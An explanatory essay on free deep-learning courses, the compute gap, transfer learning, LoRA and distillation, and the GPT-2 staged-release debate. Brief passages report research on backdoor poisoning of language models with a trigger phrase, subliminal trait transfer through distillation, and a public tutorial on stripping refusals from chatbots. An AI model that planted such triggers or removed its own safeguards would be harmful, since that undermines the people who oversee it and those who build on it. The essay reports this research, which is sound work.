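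Training a model that can chat costs more. Karpathy's nanochat, released in October 2025, has about 8,000 lines of code and covers every stage from preparing text to serving a web page. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, puts the price of a basic version at about $100, which covers renting eight H100 processors for four hours at a total of $24 an hour. Karpathy plans to use nanochat as the final project of a course from Eureka Labs, a start-up he founded.

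Stanford's CS336 goes further by having students write every component of a language model, make it run efficiently across several GPUs, predict how performance grows with scale, filter raw web pages into training data, and finally train a model to reason about mathematics. On the archived course page, Stanford (2025) tells students to expect to write at least ten times as much code as in other classes, and directs people following at home to H100s that rent for roughly $2 to $3.30 an hour. The videos are free, but Stanford had to limit campus enrolment in 2026 because of the computing required, even with a cloud company's sponsorship.

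*Build and Train a 25M Parameter LLM From Scratch on Your CPU* (Carnes, 2026) is a video course whose model trains on an ordinary laptop. *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (Raschka, 2026) offers over 11 hours of coding on reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which are used to build most current chatbots.

Some AI safety teaching materials are also openly available. The non-profit BlueDot Impact publishes the reading lists for its courses. ARENA, a training programme in London, posts its exercises as notebooks, in which learners build a small GPT and then try to work out what its parts compute. Dan Hendrycks' textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is free online.

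### Who signs up, and who finishes

The best data on course completion come from outside deep learning. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed every course that Harvard and MIT ran on edX up to May 2018, covering 565 course runs and 5.63 million learners. Of those who registered for a course, 52% never opened it. In 2017–18, 3% of those who opened a course completed it. The completion rate was 15% among people who had said in a survey that they meant to finish, and 46% among those who had paid for a certificate.

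Access was also uneven across countries. Countries the United Nations rates "very high" in human development supplied 56% of enrolments in 2017–18 and 69% of certificates. Countries rated "low" supplied 3% of enrolments and 298 certificates across the whole catalogue, though certificates cost money, so that count partly reflects who could pay. These courses covered every subject, and motivated programmers may well behave differently, but the little evidence on deep learning courses also points to heavy dropout. In a Hacker News discussion of Stanford's *CS336*, someone who had organised a study group for the course said it started with over 30 learners and ended with 8.

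More recent figures come mostly from Coursera, which sells courses and benefits from reporting large numbers. India had more than 3.6 million enrolments in generative AI courses in 2025, the most of any country, according to Free Press Journal's *India Leads Globally With 3.6 Million GenAI Enrollments In 2025*. Coursera reported in March 2026 that women's share of such enrolments worldwide had risen from 32% to 36% in a year. Its *Global Skills Report 2026* counts more than 45 enrolments a minute, but the report now includes data from Udemy, another course company, so its figures are hard to compare with earlier years.

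One person may account for several enrolments, and enrolling doesn't show that they learned anything. The course may not be about deep learning either. Popular titles in India included *Google AI Essentials*, which teaches people to use AI tools and doesn't require them to train a network. Enrolment counts also omit people who copy notebooks from GitHub.

Video views have similar problems. In a 2020 information session at the University of San Francisco, fast.ai reported over three million views and nearly a million hours watched, or about 20 minutes per view. The previous year's course had seven lessons of about two hours each, according to its opening lecture, *Lesson 1*. At that length, a million hours is enough for about 70,000 people to watch a whole course at normal speed, and surely fewer finished.

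### Do free courses lead to jobs?

*The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 880,000 people who had just earned Coursera certificates in computing, data science or business. All lived in developing countries or had no college degree. Half received reminders and a two-click way to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile. Athey and Palikot then examined the profiles of the roughly 40,000 participants who had given Coursera a link to theirs. Within about a year, 17% of the control group reported a new job, and the reminders raised this by one percentage point.

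That is a large effect for a notification, and people with the weakest job prospects gained most. But both groups had already finished their courses, so the trial measured the value of showing a certificate, not the value of the teaching. Earlier research found that people who completed a data science programme earned more than those who dropped out, but the completers may have been more determined to begin with.

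Most of the evidence about deep learning courses comes from testimonials. The fast.ai page lists former students who went on to OpenAI and Tesla or published at NeurIPS. One of them, Isaac Dimitrovsky, won an international contest to score joint damage in X-rays of people with rheumatoid arthritis. These cases show that students of the course can reach this level, but course providers naturally advertise their successes, and nobody knows how many of these people would have done as well without the course.

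### The compute divide

A free course and $100 are enough to train a small chatbot. Research often takes far more hardware, and some universities have much more of it than others. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They took 2012 as the turning point because a network trained on graphics processors unexpectedly won a major image-recognition contest that year. They used conferences in other areas of computer science to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without the rise of deep learning.

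| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, against the estimate |
|---|---|
| Largest technology companies | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap partly to computing power. Companies also had private data and were hiring professors away, and their method can't fully separate these causes. Still, the gap opened while free libraries and courses were spreading, so free materials were evidently not enough to prevent it.

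*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use. They typically had access to between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. One professor's college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected universities there to share 10,000 top-end processors. The survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media, so it is weaker evidence than the paper's timings of real models in training. Based on those timings, four A100 GPUs would need 18 days to train a language model with one billion parameters, less than half the time needed with default settings. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days.

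Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that accepted papers on large pretrained models from 2022 to 2024 used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. About three quarters of the papers had a senior author at a university, but only 13% of the work dealt with the initial, expensive stage of training. Researchers most often used Meta's downloadable Llama models. Universities therefore remain productive, largely by studying and adapting networks that companies paid to train. The hardware figures are unreliable, since only about a sixth of papers stated how many GPUs they used, and nearly half the authors who could be checked had used more than they stated. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that reporting is improving, with the share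 of language-technology papers giving both the type and number of GPUs rising from about 15% to 49%. It also found that papers with industry authors had more computing power.

Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the US National Science Foundation's pilot for a shared AI research resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Use of shared resources can still be uneven. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up 71% of users of the foundation's earlier shared computers between 2014 and 2023.

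### What teachers hold back

Someone who plans to misuse a neural network can take the same courses as everyone else, and teachers have mostly accepted this. As with libraries, restrictions would barely hinder a well-funded military and would mainly affect learners without access to a university. Defenders also need this knowledge. In *microgpt*, annotated for a course on machine learning in network security, Karpathy and Graham argue that people must understand AI systems from first principles before they can audit them. US export rules similarly exempt what universities teach in their regular courses.

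The case for openness weakens as the instruction gets more specific. Someone who knows how to train a network would still have to do nearly all the work of an attack. A tested protocol for making a virus spread more easily, or working code that exploits an unrepaired security flaw, could leave much less to do. Notebooks make this distinction harder to apply because they supply the code and weights along with the explanation. In 2024 the engineer Maxime Labonne published a free tutorial, with a notebook, on removing refusals from downloadable chatbots. Even safety lessons can be misused in this way. An optional CS336 exercise makes a model safer by training it on pairs of answers, one marked as better, but the same program would make the model less safe if someone swapped the marks.

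General deep learning courses have rarely, if ever, been withdrawn over fears of misuse. Berkeley removed more than 20,000 recordings from public view in 2017 after the US Justice Department found that many lacked captions for deaf people. US sanctions have restricted access more directly. In 2014 they forced Coursera to block learners in Iran, Cuba and Sudan, even from poetry courses, and edX to turn them away from an MIT course on aircraft aerodynamics.

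Computer security offers a closer precedent for limiting hazardous knowledge. When the University of Calgary began teaching students to write computer viruses in 2003, antivirus companies objected, and the university confined the work to a secure laboratory with no connection to outside networks. Someone who publishes a notebook can leave out a dangerous dataset or a final step, but cannot supervise the people who run the rest.

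## Pretrained networks as shared starting points

Transfer learning means adapting a pretrained network to a new task, as fast.ai's bird lesson does with resnet18. Sharing the weights as well as the code lets other people skip the expensive initial training instead of repeating it.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for pretraining and adapting Google's language network of the same name. Training the larger version took four days on 16 Cloud TPUs, Google's computers for neural networks, or 1,536 machine-hours. Starting from the finished weights, anyone could reproduce each of the paper's results in at most one hour on a single Cloud TPU. Adaptation also needs much less data. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words, but one of the tasks it was then adapted to had only 2,500 labelled examples.

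### From ImageNet to Hugging Face

The sharing of pretrained networks began with image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the version for its 2012 contest has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A network trained on it learns to detect edges, textures and shapes that are also useful for other images. *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) presented Berkeley's library of the same name, along with a set of trained reference models. The project also ran a Model Zoo, which BVLC, the Berkeley group behind Caffe, described as a "public clearinghouse" for models. According to Caffe's *model zoo* page, each entry was a folder with a weights file and a readme, and outsiders listed their models on a wiki that anyone could edit.

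Text followed in 2013, when Google researchers released word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. It trains a small network to predict words from their neighbours, so words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Google also posted ready-made vectors for three million words and phrases, learned from about 100 billion words of news. A developer could use them as the first layer of a spam filter, but still had to train the rest from scratch. "Bank" also had the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

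BERT supplied nearly the whole network needed for a new task, and its representation of a word depends on the surrounding sentence. During pretraining, Google's program picked 15% of the words and word fragments in each passage, hid most of them, and adjusted the weights to improve the network's predictions of the originals from the text on both sides. This required no human labeling. Google released the code and weights for versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and BERT set records on eleven language tasks. To sort sentences into two groups, the smaller version needs only one new layer, with 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights.

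Hugging Face, then a start-up with a chatbot app, rewrote BERT for PyTorch within weeks, and that code grew into its Transformers library. In *Transformers*, Wolf, Debut and colleagues (2019) describe a common interface for many kinds of language network, and a hub where anyone with an account can post a model that others can load with two lines of code. Plotly, which makes data dashboards, found a summarising model there and deployed it without training anything. The hub held 2,097 user models by mid-2020, and Hugging Face (2026) now counts more than two million.

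### Replacing the last layer

Suppose a botanist has a few hundred photos of ten kinds of leaf and wants a program to tell them apart. She downloads ResNet-50, an image network with about 25.6 million parameters. Most of it turns a photo into 2,048 numbers, called features. The last layer turns those features into 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet category. It has one weight for every pairing of a feature with a category, plus one constant per category:

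1,000 × 2,048 + 1,000 = 2,049,000 parameters

She replaces this layer with one that has ten outputs:

10 × 2,048 + 10 = 20,490 parameters

She freezes everything else, which means that training leaves those 23.5 million parameters as they are. In PyTorch this takes a few lines:

```
model = resnet50(weights="IMAGENET1K_V2")
for p in model.parameters():
    p.requires_grad = False            # freeze
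model.fc = torch.nn.Linear(2048, 10)   # 20,490 new parameters
```

Training now adjusts fewer than 0.1% of the parameters. The frozen layers produce the same features for a photo every time, so the program can compute them once, store them, and train the last layer in seconds on a laptop.

With more photos, she could also fine-tune the rest of the network, using a small step size so that the first updates don't damage weights that already work. This is risky with only a few hundred photos, because a network with 23.5 million adjustable numbers can memorise them without learning what distinguishes the leaves.

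### How much of a network carries over

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested layer by layer whether features learned for one task could serve another. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the resulting network performed as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general enough to serve both tasks.

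The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Transferring the third as well reduced accuracy a little, and transferring layers four to seven reduced it more. The later layers' specialisation for A explained only part of this loss. In a control experiment, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from the B network, froze them and retrained the rest on B itself, and accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle. Neighbouring layers depended on one another, and retraining only the upper layers could not restore that coordination. Specialisation mattered most in layers six and seven.

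Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss, and the networks then beat those trained only on B by 1.6% on average. Longer training can't explain this, because control networks trained for just as long on B alone did not improve in the same way. Transfer worked less well when A contained man-made objects and B natural ones. Even that is a mild test, since both halves came from ImageNet, and X-rays and satellite images differ much more from ImageNet photographs than the two halves differ from each other.

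### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large language model takes far more memory than running it. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for every weight it changes, one of the gradients and one of their squares. Each adapted model is also another file as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft, avoid both problems by leaving the original weights alone and training a small correction beside them. Where a layer used to compute W₀x, it now computes

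h = W₀x + BAx

W₀ is the frozen grid of weights. B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one, and their product BA has the same shape as W₀. The rank is the width of B, which is also the height of A. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives a grid with the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), where the second row is double the first. So a low-rank correction can't change every weight independently. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model rarely requires independent changes because the necessary changes follow a few broad patterns.

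The saving is large. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a layer's width and uses a rank of 8. For a square grid of that size:

full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
LoRA: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4%

B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ once, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

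For GPT-3, using an even lower rank and correcting only some of the grids shrank the file for each adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred versions would take up about 354 GB, including one copy of GPT-3 itself, instead of 35 TB. LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning on a standard set of language tests, where a model called RoBERTa averaged 89.0 with LoRA, which trained 0.8 million parameters, and 88.9 with full fine-tuning of all 355 million. These results come from LoRA's inventors, and tasks further from what the model already knows may need a higher rank.

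LoRA makes adapted models easier to share, because people can post a small file of weight changes for others to use with a base model they download once. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) applies it to industrial 3D printing, a field that could hardly afford to train its own language model. The file is useless without the base weights, so people can adapt a closed model only if its developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

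### Distillation

Transfer learning reuses the weights of a pretrained network. Distillation instead transfers a network's behaviour, by training a second network (the student) on the outputs of the first (the teacher). The student is usually smaller and needs less computation to run.

Suppose a teacher looks at a photo of a husky and gives a probability of 88% to "husky", 12% to "wolf" and 0.2% to "teapot". The ordinary label is just "husky". The teacher's answer also contains the information that huskies look something like wolves and nothing like teapots, and the student can learn this from a single photo. If the teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, training reduces the loss

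L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

which is lowest when the two sets match. The small probabilities have little effect on this sum, so developers often soften the teacher's answer first, by dividing its raw scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the same scores give about 71%, 26% and 3.5%.

Hugging Face used distillation to make DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million. The company reports that DistilBERT keeps 97% of BERT's performance on language tests. For chatbots, the procedure is often simpler. A developer collects the teacher's answers and fine-tunes the student on them as ordinary text. The developer only needs to be able to use the teacher, with or without permission, so this also works on closed models, whose developers often object.

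A student model can pick up traits that its developer did not intend. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats as well. The original experiments found no such effect when the teacher and student came from different pretrained models. The 2026 paper, as its title indicates, attributes the effect to LoRA. Whatever the cause, checking the training text for mentions of cats would not have revealed the problem, because the text contained only numbers.

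### Inherited flaws

A model built from pretrained weights starts with everything in them, including the mistakes. Google's word vectors, trained on news articles, were an early example. In 2016 researchers found that the vectors completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and any model built on them started with that association.

Careful fine-tuning does not necessarily remove such flaws. In the one-weight network, the gradient was the error multiplied by the input x. If a feature never appears in the new data, its x is always zero, so its gradient is zero and its weight never changes. Deep networks are more complicated, but Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found much the same effect in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photos, trained a network on the result and fine-tuned it for other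 tasks whose photos had no squares. Adding the square to a test photo then caused more errors than it did in networks fine-tuned from one trained on the unaltered photos.

The effect was weaker when they retrained every layer. Adding squares to the new training photos at random, so that a square predicted nothing, removed the effect in networks whose layers could all change, but not in those with frozen layers. The botanist's method of freezing layers takes less computation, but it also preserves more of the pretrained network's faults. These faults can exist without anyone planting them. Ordinary ImageNet networks, adapted to a dataset with no tennis balls in it, still reacted to a yellow circle, while networks trained from scratch on the same data did not.

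In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether language models' cognitive biases come more from pretraining or from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, training each combination three times. They then scored the resulting models on 32 biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. On a scale where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by fine-tuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014.

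All three numbers are low, so the parent's influence was detectable but far from total. The experiment used LoRA, which leaves the parent's weights in place and so might preserve more of its influence. This is less of a concern because fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. However, *From Global to Local* (2025) found that versions of CLIP, a network that links pictures with text, grew more alike after enough further training, so differences between parents do not always survive. Where bias does carry over, reducing it in the parent also helps the derivatives, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

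Plain errors in the training data are harder to trace. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels on ImageNet's validation images, which researchers use for testing, were wrong. Correcting a dataset does not fix the networks already trained on it or the models built from those networks.

An attacker can also plant a trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included some poisoned documents. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. Someone trying out such a model before building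 on it would almost certainly not notice the flaw. In a related test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger. Some of the team work at Anthropic, which sells closed models, but closed models also learn from public web text and face the same attack.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models from the hub that a security scanner had flagged, either for files that can run hidden commands or for suspicious behaviour built into the network. Public code on GitHub referred to 3,757 of them (22%). Developers had fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 new models, 43 of which the scanner had also flagged.

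One small distilled model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appears in 449 code repositories. Only four of its 24 derivatives have switched to the safetensors format. A flag from a scan is a warning, not proof of an attack, and the flagged model that appears most often in public code is a harmless test file from Hugging Face. Still, most of the 24 derivatives had never been scanned, and Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the code they analysed that developers checked where a model came from.

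### Model cards and datasheets

People who reuse a model need to know what went into it. Caffe's readme files were a modest start. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet explains why and how someone collected the data, whom it describes and what it should not be used for. A year later Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others, mostly at Google, proposed model cards, which cover a model's intended uses, its limitations, and its accuracy for different groups of people. Separate accuracy figures can show that a face-recognition system works well for men and badly for women, a difference that an average can hide.

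Hugging Face gives every uploaded model a page with space for a model card, but the uploader decides what to write. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each.

| Information the tool found | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
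| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
| Safety risks | 10% |

The tool surely missed some information. It found no evaluation results or statements of intended use for any of the models, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation results in over 90% of the 100 model cards it assessed. The true figures are therefore probably higher than those in the table, though that smaller audit also found that several safety-related topics were missing from more than half of the cards.

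Models with one kind of documentation tend to have other kinds too. Among models with named datasets and a linked paper, 49% also had a description of technical limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither. Even a completed field may contain little information, and the tool can't check whether it is accurate. Naming the parent model is also voluntary, so Nguyen and colleagues' count of 419 derivatives includes only those whose makers declared them.

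## GPT-2 and the first argument over withholding a model

When Google published BERT's code and weights in 2018, researchers regarded this as normal. Laboratories that kept something back usually did so to stay ahead of competitors. Earlier that year, 26 researchers had asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) whether safety might sometimes be a reason to withhold work too. Drawing on a 2017 workshop in Oxford, they looked about five years ahead and expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, for example by writing personalised phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) in bulk. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as imitating a person's voice.

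Brundage and colleagues asked researchers to think about misuse when choosing what to work on, and to learn from fields such as computer security, where people who find a flaw often delay publishing it until the software's maker can fix it. They did not propose a rule about publication, but listed options to study, including assessing risks before publication, sharing some results only with trusted organisations, and letting customers use a system on the developer's computers without receiving the technology. They worried that companies would use safety as an excuse to protect their business, so they wanted anyone who withheld research to explain why in public.

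Several of them worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, or joined it soon after. A year later, OpenAI tried the idea on one of its own models.

### A release in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word of a text, using eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time. It also repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

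In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. It released the smallest version of GPT-2 with code for generating text, but withheld the larger models' weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

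In its February post, OpenAI promised only another public discussion in six months. It announced its staged release plan in May, when it published the next larger version of the model.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template contract for sharing models |
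| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, because it had miscounted.

Releasing a model's versions in order of size, smallest first, lets the developer see what people do with a weaker version before deciding whether to release a stronger one. OpenAI also gave four university groups early access to the larger versions, under a non-commercial contract or through a secure connection. In August it said that a partner's findings or evidence of misuse could still change its plan to publish the largest model.

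### What the tests found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) collects the results of tests by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early experiment, a person picked the three or four most readable of every 20 stories. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found those from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for real New York Times articles. OpenAI's August post cites one group of readers who found 72% of the GPT-2 articles credible and 83% of the real ones.

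Picking the best stories by hand hides a model's failures, so Kreps and McCain ran a second experiment without hand-picking. They used each of the three larger versions of GPT-2 to generate 300 stories that continued the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar clutter. About 200 people per version then read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and these ratings gave a score out of 10.

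| Version | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the largest model. The result suggests that the final step added little, at least for stories about one ship. But it can't show that the 774-million version had been safe to release. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one can approve several small increases that add up to a large one.

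Some readers also noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Others were more alert, and one complained that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Several suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

OpenAI tested whether software could do better. Its simplest detector used the frequency of words and word pairs. On a test where guessing would score 50%, its accuracy was 88% on the smallest model's ordinary output but only 74% on the largest's. A detector made by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached about 95% on the largest model. Short passages were harder to classify, and an attacker could make detection harder still by fine-tuning GPT-2. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, one detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

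Even 95% is too low for a busy website. Suppose people and machines submit a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds:

machine-written posts flagged: 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500
human posts flagged: 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500

About five in every six flagged posts would have been written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human-written ones. OpenAI thought a working system would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%, and recommended combining detectors with human judgment and information about the accounts that post the text.

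Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned separate copies on white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works and anarchist writing. Each copy then produced about 50 long passages from the same opening about the greatest danger facing the world. Word counts and automatic sorting by topic showed that the copies had picked up the vocabulary of their sources and that their passages fell into fairly distinct groups. The copies were not always consistent, and the white supremacist one produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one manifesto had set out such arguments to reject them.

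The experiment showed that fine-tuning on a small amount of material could produce text in an extremist style. It did not measure whether the text would persuade anyone. Fine-tuning also made the passages much harder for an existing detector to recognise, though the sample was small. The detector almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be good reason to investigate that account.

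OpenAI's staff also looked for actual misuse, mainly on public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, but most showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November they had seen some interest in spam and phishing but no code. In its final post, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is reasonable evidence about amateurs, but not about intelligence agencies or organised criminals, who don't plan their work on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

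### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Many language researchers suspected a publicity stunt. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret only to make it sound special. Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, agreed that GPT-2 was mainly an enlarged version of an earlier model. But everyone outside the field who had talked to Howard about it was amazed, and in technology the hard part is often showing that something can be done at all. If so, OpenAI revealed some of its most useful information when it announced the model.

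OpenAI's main defence was that it had described the decision as uncertain from the start and invited debate. It eventually released the whole model, which counts against the suspicion that it simply wanted to keep the model to itself. But the decision did attract publicity, and this did some harm, since OpenAI's own monitors believed that press coverage had prompted most of the early talk of misuse.

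Others worried that withholding the model would hinder research. Howard estimated that renting 80 GPUs for a month to train a model like GPT-2 would cost about $50,000, and that trial and error might double the bill. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but many university groups could not. OpenAI's partnerships helped only four groups, and each agreement required long negotiations. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models.

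Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the fullest case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored picture. Zhang therefore argued that publishing GPT-2 would teach the public to be sceptical. He also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy and that outsiders could no longer check surprising results.

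A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the comparison to Photoshop. One difference is volume, since a person has to edit each picture but a language model can write thousands of comments overnight. The Cornell readers' willingness to excuse errors also counts against Zhang's argument, although probably few of them had heard of GPT-2. If people do become more sceptical, they may start to doubt true reports as well.

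OpenAI never said how convincing the text would have to be, or how much misuse it would have to find, before it stopped. In May it listed the factors it had considered, including ease of use, demand for beneficial uses and the chance that others would publish a similar model, but did not say how much each one counted. Zhang suggested committing to a release date, which would have given researchers certainty but left OpenAI less room to react to bad news. In November Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they had found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and said the field urgently needed a better method.

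### Two master's students and $50,000 of computing

In August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Both were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of building language models. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted the code for Grover, a fake-news generator that researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 had built to study the threat, to follow GPT-2's training method. They rebuilt the dataset by collecting web pages from Reddit links with more than three upvotes, then removing duplicates, very short pages and text in other languages.

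The computing for the students' copy of GPT-2 would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google donated it. On most tests, the copy predicted text about as well as OpenAI had reported for the original. The students said they published it because many others could make a similar copy and because large language models were the best tool for detecting text from such models.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had already trained a model the same size as GPT-2, which took about a week on Google's processors according to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. Leahy intended to publish it but decided against it after talking to other researchers. The model was much weaker than GPT-2, as Leahy admitted in an *Addendum*. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters.

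Withholding the weights kept a comparable model off the public internet for about six months. Part of that delay depended on restraint by other groups, and a release by just one of them was enough to end it. OpenAI also made copying easier by publishing a paper and a small model. Keeping those secret might have extended the delay, but it would have left the public without warning and outsiders with nothing to study.

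The episode does not show that anyone could have built GPT-2, because the students had a university laboratory and free use of expensive hardware. A small group of spammers would have struggled to match those resources, but could have used the finished weights immediately. Withholding the weights therefore delayed some people for more than six months, until somebody published weights. Training has since become much cheaper. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes how Karpathy's code can train the smallest version on one rented server.

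The students published their dataset too. In early 2023 it was the most downloaded dataset on Hugging Face, with about 1.2 million downloads in February, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Gokaslan says it became popular because OpenAI never released its own dataset.

### Why a language model is not a software flaw

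OpenAI described its policy as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling everyone else. Gokaslan criticised OpenAI using the same comparison, pointing out that the delay in computer security is often only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the analogy with computer security, which both relied on, doesn't fit very well.

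Publishing software flaws often improves security because suppliers can fix them. If someone discovers a flaw that lets strangers read a company's email, the supplier can usually write a patch within weeks that fixes it completely, and customers' computers may install the patch automatically. Criminals could well have found the flaw themselves, so keeping quiet wouldn't have protected anyone for long.

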